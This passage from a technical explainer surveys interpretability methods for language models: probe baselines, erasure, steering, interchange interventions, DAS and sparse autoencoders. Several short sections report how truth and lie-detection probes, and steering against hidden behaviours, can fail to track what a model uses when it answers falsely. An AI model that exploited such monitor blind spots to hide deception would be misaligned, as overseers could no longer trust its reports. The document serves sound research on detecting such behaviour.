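| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
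| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The last three columns give the share of the headroom that each probe recovered. For the mine/theirs labels, the last floor is 0.81. The linear black/white probe was 74% accurate, well above the 46% from guessing but below the accuracy of predictions based on a record of who placed each disc. The linear mine/theirs probe recovered nearly all of the headroom. Both probes read the same network, so a score below the floor can result from probing for the quantity in the wrong form.

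The 45% figure for the nonlinear probe is probably much too low. Garg retrained this probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and got 89% accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues had reached 98.3%. With their score, the share would be roughly 90%, although the test positions were not identical.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and they find that the models learned similar features.

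### Truth within and across datasets

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) collects simple true and false statements about city locations ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers, and other topics, along with negated versions of some of these. In the larger Llama-2 models, the activations for true and false statements within one dataset separated visibly along the main directions of variation. A probe trained on one topic often worked on another. The paper's preferred probe uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

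To check whether the probes had found likely text instead of true text, they also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more likely, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely. In the negated translations, for example, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89, because a model still gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is not in".

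Garg set the floor for these datasets with a predictor that used only the words and short runs of characters in each statement. It scored near chance within most of the datasets, but reached 99% for "x is larger than y" and 97% for "x is smaller than y". A predictor can get nearly all of these comparisons right by learning which number words usually come first in the true ones. A high score within these two datasets is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

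Transfer between topics is much better evidence, because wording learned on one topic seldom helps on another. When trained on both number datasets and tested on Spanish translations, Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97% against a floor of 49%, recovering 94% of the headroom. When trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the probes reached 96% and 99% on the two larger models, against a floor of 50%.

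Two other transfers show a limit of the formula. A floor trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" gets every statement wrong, because the same wording now has the opposite label. The largest model's probe was 55% accurate, barely better than chance, but the formula would put it at 55% of the headroom. When a floor is far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of applying the formula.

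Even successful transfer does not show that a probe tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so their probes may track what people commonly believe. Later tests have found other ways that truth probes fail.

A model might plausibly learn something like truth because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts, then slowly learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

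### Who the user is

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or social class. After the user's last message they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of this added text. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A second set, which they call control probes, read the activation at the end of the user's message and were slightly less accurate.

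| Attribute | Floor from wording | Reading probe | Control probe | GPT-4's agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% | not reported |
| Social class | 96% | 97% | 95% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. Even at their best layer, the probes did no better than a classifier that counts words and characters, although Chen and colleagues had argued that rising accuracy in deeper layers showed the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

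The last column suggests what the word-and-character classifier may have learned. To check the labels, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the users' attributes. For age, it agreed with the labels 88% of the time, less often than the classifier did. The classifier had training examples, so it could learn how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat typically write an adolescent, including habits that are poor evidence of how real adolescents write. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. GPT-4's 88% is not a ceiling for age either, because a second judge's agreement with the labels limits a probe's score only if the remaining errors are unpredictable.

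Chen and colleagues also tested the dashboard on 19 real people, for whom the probes averaged 78% accuracy on age, gender and education after six turns. All 19 were adults with degrees, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, university-educated, female" for everyone would have averaged more than 80%. The probes were trained without information about who would take part, so they may still have picked up something real about the participants, but the score alone does not show that they did.

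Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The synthetic conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so there is almost no gap between the floor and the ceiling in which to detect such a model.

### What can distort the recovered share

The result can depend on the choice of floor. In Othello, the linear black/white probe went from recovering a third of the headroom to falling below the floor as Garg added simple inputs to the floor. A researcher who chose the floor after seeing the scores could reach either conclusion. Garg recommends choosing the floor beforehand and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors of increasing strength. Sometimes the choice matters little. In a model that predicts molecular properties, the share of headroom recovered for one electron energy stayed between 69% and 71% across four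 floors.

Underestimating either reference point inflates the share. In the meta-analysis experiment, estimating the ceiling with linear probes gave 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, which raised the recovered share from 0.78 to 0.95. A floor can be too low because the predictor is too simple or has too few examples. A predictor based on spelling, for instance, would probably improve with more place names to learn from, and the headroom would shrink even though Llama-2 had not changed.

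Setting the ceiling to 1 has the opposite effect. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the largest model's share would be 88% instead of 77%. The two errors partly cancel, but by an unknown amount, so Garg treats the shares for language models as approximate.

The share is unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. For a user's age, the gap is about two points of accuracy, so a one-point change in the probe's accuracy moves the share by about 50 percentage points. For education, the control probes have a share of −117%. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores.

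Finally, the recovered share doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Chen and colleagues' control probes all scored below the wording floor. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along those probes' directions, its answers changed to suit the chosen kind of user on 93% to 100% of the test questions, as judged by GPT-4. For the more accurate reading probes, the figure was 80% to 93%.

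## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

Chen and colleagues' steering results suggest that a probe's score is a poor guide to whether the network uses what the probe has found. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and see what happens to the output. Researchers can do this in several ways, all of which can give misleading results.

### Erasing, steering and swapping

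The usual starting point is the direction of the probe's weights, rescaled to a length of 1 and written v.

Erasure removes the component of an activation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

One test removes the part of the network's activation h that lies along the probe's direction v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result, h′, is (0, 4). The network then finishes its run from h′. If it does worse at its task, it needed something along v, at least on those inputs.

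Erasing one direction often leaves the target property decodable from the remaining activations. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher trains a new probe on the erased activations, erases its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. *Decodability is Not Causality* recounts Elazar and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property. An erasure should also leave unrelated information intact, which gets harder with every direction removed.

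To check for general damage, researchers compare the result with erasing random directions. This comparison can be unfair, because a probe's direction may account for much more of the activation than a random one does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They found the direction that separates text from images in models trained on both, and erased it while the models solved problems stated only in words. Erasing it in one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. They then erased the direction across a block of layers, and compared this with erasing random directions that removed equally large parts of the activations. Navigation accuracy fell by 15.2 points more than logic accuracy when they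 erased the real direction, but by 1.9 points less when they erased the random ones.

Steering adds a push of a chosen size:

h′ = h + αv

Steering can show that a direction is able to influence the output, but not that the network normally relies on it. As the forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026) points out, strong enough steering along a direction that only correlates with the one the network uses can push the activation across a decision boundary. The post recommends erasure as a further check. In 22 test cases, its protocol identified all 17 directions that the models relied on and flagged the other five.

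Results from steering vary widely. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe on Gemma-3-27B predicted which of two tasks the model would choose, and steering along it controlled the choice, even when the model played different characters. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models. They built their direction from questions Anthropic had used for a successful probe of this kind, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions.

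An interchange intervention avoids having to choose the strength of the push, because it copies the component along v from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a base input, and changes the base activation to

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Suppose the base prompt is about someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt is about someone born in the 1980s. If v is the direction the model uses for birth years, the model's output for the first person's birth decade should change to the 1980s after the swap. Researchers also swap whole activations, which they usually call activation patching.

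Scoring such swaps requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying the source's intermediate sum, 9, into the base run should produce 9 + 3 = 12. The ordinary answers are 6 and 15, so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Like a probe's accuracy, it needs a baseline, because a swap that has no effect on the network still counts as a success when the algorithm's answer is the same before and after the swap.

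Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns the direction from the outcomes of these swaps. It starts with a random direction, swaps along it for many pairs, and measures how far the outputs are from what the hypothesis predicts. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to reduce this gap, keeping the network's weights fixed. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps a few of the rotated coordinates. DAS is a useful comparison for probes because it is not trained to predict the target from the activations.

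### Why the best-fitting probe can point the wrong way

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen compared DAS with ordinary least-squares probes and ridge probes, which penalize large weights. They argue that a least-squares probe tends to put its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary and which the network often doesn't use.

The argument follows from the formula for the weights. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. If one describes each activation by its position along these components, with all averages subtracted, the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component:

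minimise Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Here zⱼ is the position of example j along the component, fⱼ is its target, w is the weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. In a sample of n points, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it, typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Its weight is then about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

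Suppose a probe is fitted without a penalty to 8,000 examples, and the target has a standard deviation of 1. If a component that the network uses has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the probe gives it a weight of 0.25. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as large. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces these weights to 0.19 and 0.00009.

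The large weight multiplies tiny values, so it hardly affects the probe's predictions, and the problem is hard to detect from the score. But an intervention depends on the direction of the weights, and most of the weight now lies on a component that the network may not use.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks, including the Mess3 transformer from Shai and colleagues' study, which had left open whether the network uses the beliefs. They fitted probes for the ideal beliefs using all sequences of one to eight tokens. They then made the smallest change to the activation that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those implied by that belief.

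The other was Llama-2-7B, which they gave prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They probed for the birth year at the last token of the name, in layer 8, and replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another's. The output they measured was the model's average prediction for the next digit, which gives the decade.

| Network | Direction | Squared error in decoding | Squared error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
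|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least-squares probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Mess3 | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2 | Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Llama-2 | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Llama-2 | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the least-squares probe had by far the lowest decoding error, but intervening along its directions barely changed the output. The ridge probe had about 42 times the squared error, yet it steered the network almost as well as DAS. On Llama-2, intervening along the least-squares probe's direction gave 13.7, the same as no intervention, and the other two directions roughly halved that value.

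An ordinary held-out test would have exposed the problem on Llama-2. When Emneby and colleagues split the data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But on Mess3, the least-squares probe remained about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences and was still inert. So good generalisation doesn't guarantee that the network uses a probe's direction.

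The agreement between ridge and DAS is the most informative result. The ridge probes were trained only to decode, and the intervention results were used only to choose the penalty from about a dozen values. Yet on Llama-2 the chosen direction was 26° from the one DAS found, whereas two random directions would be nearly perpendicular. Ridge did not simply pick the direction with the most variance, since the probe gave little weight to the largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570.

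### Limits of the Mess3 and Llama-2 results

On Mess3, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open why such low-variance components covary with the beliefs at all, but this one is probably a constant direction that varies only through rounding errors. They read the activations after the final layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of an activation's numbers and divides by their spread, then rescales and shifts each number by a fixed amount. Before the rescaling, the numbers sum to zero, so one direction of the result is constant whatever the input. Rounding errors would give that direction a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

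The remaining weight also lay on very quiet components. When Emneby and colleagues let DAS search the seven heaviest components, which held over 99.9% of the weight, it found no direction that moved the output. On Llama-2 they probed the residual stream itself, where the weight was spread over many components. The least-squares probe had no effect on the output there either, so the failure isn't peculiar to the first site, though the extreme concentration of weight may well be. DAS also found no working direction in the 100 heaviest components on Llama-2, but these held only about 35% of the weight.

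Calling the least-squares directions on Mess3 "inert" means only that the network's output does not depend on variation of the size that naturally occurs along them. That variation is about 20,000 times smaller than the variation along the ridge directions, so the edits that move the probe's reading are smaller by a similar factor. Edits that small would do little in almost any direction, so the test does not rule out an effect from a larger edit.

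The successful interventions also have limits. On Mess3, the activations after the final normalisation go straight to the step that computes next-token probabilities, and the beliefs are a linear function of those probabilities. Steering these activations shows that the output depends on the ridge directions, but it doesn't show that the network computes each belief from the previous one, as Bayes' rule would.

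On Llama-2, the typical error after a swap was still more than two and a half decades. If birth decades were evenly spread, an edit that made the model predict the middle of the century for everyone would score about 8.3, not much worse than the ridge probe's 7.1. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty and trained DAS on the same data they used to evaluate them.

They recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by decoding accuracy, which is sensible advice for anyone who wants to steer with a probe. However, their theory proves only that unpenalised regression is prone to this failure. It doesn't prove that ridge will find the directions a network uses. It also covers only continuous targets, whereas most probes for things like truth or deception are classifiers.

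### Other gaps between decoding and use

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. They probed for depth (how many brackets are open) and for the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs.

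In the main network, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. For distance the correlation was 0.35, and the R² was −0.17, so "decodable" is a generous description of distance. Erasing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with random ones:

| Directions erased | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
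|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing the probe's directions harmed the network's performance less than removing random ones, possibly because the distance probe, like the least-squares probes above, relied on quiet directions. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues stopped the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

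The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned an image model to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The model computes an activation for each patch of the image and one for a summary token, and it computes its answer from the summary token's activation. Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes, made a version with one shape removed, ran the model on both, and swapped activations between the two runs.

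One image contained two shapes, and the other contained only one of them. The researchers copied the shared shape's activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although linear probes could barely read the count from shape patches there. In the final layers, probes read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping their activations no longer changed the answer. For the summary token, probes could already read the count with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping its activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

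The low probe accuracy in the middle layers may be partly due to a shortage of data, since the probes had 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers each. But the information in those layers does seem rough. When Huang and Chang copied a shape from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the network's answer rose to two and never reached three.

Such gaps can also occur within a single probe direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and erasing its whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. The paper then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 learned features, and ranked these once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's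 answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

| What the experimenters removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features selected for how much they contribute to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
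| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe had a modest effect because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active. Features selected by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on both alignment and activity, had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features matter unless they are combined with the activations.

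The paper also takes the direction of the changes as a sign that these features carry evidence for "true". Removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from true to false and only four from false to true. However, 710 of the model's 800 answers were originally "true", so the removal changed 12% of the "true" answers and 4% of the "false" ones.

For lie detection, the most serious gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses is described in a forum report, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026). Ghosh asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, they said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". Erasing the truth directions reduced the effect on the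 answers by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the role changed the answers mostly without using those directions. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its reading correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The result is relevant to work such as *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which uses linear truth probes to study whether role-play changes what a model represents as true or only its answers. If Ghosh is right, the probe's reading and the model's answer can change together without one causing the other.

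### How erasure can miss real use

If a network can still do its task after an erasure, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use the erased information, because it may have another route to the same answer. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth it did not, because the first layer also carried some of the information. Blocking both connections made that network fail too. If they had trained only the fourth network and blocked only the second-layer connection, they might have concluded that it didn't need to attend to the subject.

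The choice of layer also matters. Huang and Chang suggest that swapping the summary token in the middle layers fails because later layers are still writing the count into it and so change the swapped value. A researcher who intervened only at the layer where the probe first exceeded 90% would have wrongly concluded that the summary token does not matter.

An appendix to the bracket study complicates its null result for depth and distance. Attention compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, both computed from the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues translated the probe's directions into the query and key spaces and erased them there. The share of attention on the correct bracket, normally about 98% or more, fell by 78 percentage points when they removed 8 dimensions and by 89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention step probably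 uses the geometry that the probes found.

The difference may come from where they intervened. They fitted the probes to the output of the last block and seem to have erased the directions there as well. Attention has already found the right bracket by then, so erasure at that stage cannot show whether finding it depended on those directions. They also report the query and key result without figures for random directions, and removing any 32 of 64 dimensions from both sides of a comparison might disrupt it. The study establishes that these networks need the connection to the matching bracket, but whether they use depth and distance is still open.

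### How a swap can create its own effect

A successful intervention can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping a direction can change the output in exactly the predicted way by switching on a pathway that is normally idle. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

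h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first unit varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

We now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 3. The base activation is (3, 0, 3). Along v, the source and base differ by (5 − 3)/√2, so the swap adds (1, 1, 0) and produces (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the source's value. The swap produces the source's value for any pair of inputs, so this direction has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, although neither of the units it combines affects the output in a normal run. The disconnected unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, which can change the output.

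Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John handed some milk to", GPT-2 Small can supply the missing name, Mary. Earlier work had traced how information about the order of the names passes between attention heads, and found no important role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP anyway and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, where 100% means no preference remained on average.

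| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though swapping everything in the MLP had none. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, and they think it really carries the signal. An MLP like this one is especially prone to the illusion because it computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

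In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

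The toy network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusory direction becomes the faithful one if one describes the network's hidden layer in rotated coordinates, so within a single layer only the choice of coordinates separates the two. The distinction is more substantial in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. If replacing the entire MLP activation doesn't disturb a signal, it is hard to see how a direction inside the MLP could normally carry it. Comparing the effect of replacing one direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation therefore seems worthwhile, whatever one calls the result.

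Emneby and colleagues say they limited this risk on Llama-2 by copying only values that the source activation had. This gives little protection, because the swaps in GPT-2 also copied real values, and combining them with the rest of the activation was unnatural. The agreement between ridge and DAS is a better defence. A dormant direction barely varies with the target, so a suitably penalised probe gives it almost no weight. A direction that both methods find is therefore less likely to depend on a dormant pathway.

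### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS looks for a direction or a flat subspace, but some quantities lie along curves. A more flexible map between the activations and the variables of the hypothesised algorithm might therefore seem better. The experimenter would convert the activation with the map, swap the relevant coordinates, and convert the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some map aligns the two perfectly. Like an overly flexible probe, a sufficiently complex map can itself compute each step of the algorithm from any activation that identifies the input.

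They confirmed this in experiments. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On a simpler reasoning task, the maps reached over 80% accuracy on random networks.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is not always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even a restricted map may not single out one algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues showed that several can fit the same network. It may help that, as the Pythia models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the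 accuracy the map can produce by itself, much as a control task does for a probe.

### What a partial effect shows

Most real interventions succeed only partly. For example, erasing a truth direction might change 18% of answers, or swapping a birth-year direction might halve the error. Such numbers can't be read as the share of the behaviour that the direction explains, because the effects of erasing different directions need not add up to 100%. If either of two copies of a signal is enough for the right answer, erasing just one has no effect, even though erasing both removes the behaviour. If the network needs both copies, erasing either one removes the behaviour, so the shares would add up to 200%.

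The choice of outcome also matters, because counting changed answers misses every case in which the model became less confident without changing its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing 96 of the features that ranked high for both the probe and the model lowered the average margin in favour of answering "true" from 2.28 to 0.10, but changed only 31% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues make a similar point about an intervention on one component that removes half of a model's preference but changes almost no answers. Intervening on three such components together would reliably change the answer.

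A partial effect is good evidence that the network makes some use of a direction if the effect is clearly larger than that of random directions matched for size, and if the edit leaves the network in a state that could plausibly occur. It is a poor estimate of how much the network uses the direction, because backup routes can make the effect too small and dormant pathways can make it too large. For birth years, the evidence supports the claim that Llama-2's answer depends partly on a direction in layer 8 that a ridge probe can find, but it doesn't rule out other records of the year in the model.

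## Replacing activations with the part that is explained

Erasing a direction shows whether the network's behaviour depends on something a researcher has explained. Conversely, she can keep only the part of an activation that she has explained, run the rest of the network on it, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. An explanation that leaves out 20% of the variance passes this test if the behaviour barely changes. The test suits methods that try to explain a whole activation instead of one quantity in it, chiefly sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

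### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder has one fixed direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, zⱼ the value of latent j, dⱼ its direction and b a constant vector. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero. One common design, TopK, keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers each. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

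The hope is that each direction stands for one concept, so that the active latents list what the activation contains. Training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, however, so researchers have to check separately whether the latents mean anything. They measure accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Explained variance, in the second of the two senses distinguished earlier, is 1 − FVU. A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the network will behave the same, because the network may depend on directions with little variance.

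### What "95% recovered" can hide

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers put x̂ in place of x and look at the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They usually compare the damage with that of setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

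Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 8.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.3. The loss recovered is 5.7/6, or 95%. But the remaining difference of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the 2.8-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, so with the reconstruction, the model performs about as well as one a seventh of its size. If zeros had raised the loss to 12.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 97%.

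Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the residual stream, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They recommend reporting this compute equivalent because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores well by comparison.

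Loss recovered also misses any change in the model's predictions that does not change the correct token's probability. If the model still gives that token 40% but divides the other 60% differently among the remaining tokens, the loss stays the same. Researchers therefore often also report the KL divergence, which compares all the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement.

### Is the leftover harmless?

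If the unexplained part of an activation were just noise, removing it should do no more harm than adding noise of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small by comparing each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, which Gurnee called pathological.

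As in the erasure tests, the random comparison was unfair, because a purely random push goes mostly in directions along which activations vary little. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used pushes along the difference between two random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations. At layer 6, these pushes changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers. So the errors are not unusually harmful for their size, but they still do about as much damage as a realistic change to what the activation contains.

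Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAE errors have structure. An activation fully determines its own SAE error, so some function must predict the error from the activation. A linear function did this surprisingly well, explaining between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on held-out activations from Gemma and Llama models, depending on the SAE. Linear probes also predicted the size of each error, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.95 outside the first and last layers. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

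The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as SAEs grow, so it probably contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the rest stayed about the same size however many latents the SAE had, provided the number of active latents was fixed. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the rest also affects the model's behaviour.

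Gao and colleagues had seen signs of the same limit. Their formula for how error falls with the number of latents includes a constant that remains however many latents the SAE has. For 32 active latents, this constant is about 20% of the variance, if the formula holds that far beyond the SAEs they trained. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or other structure that SAEs cannot capture.

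The missing part can matter even more to a particular behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines how Gemma-2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and reports that removing the SAE errors from the circuit completely destroyed the model's performance. A description of the circuit using latents alone would have left out something essential.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

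Even a perfect reconstruction may explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign each possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation with one active latent but reveal no structure in them.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that explain much of the variance in activations also find the true features, using artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as seems to be true in language models. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered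 43%.

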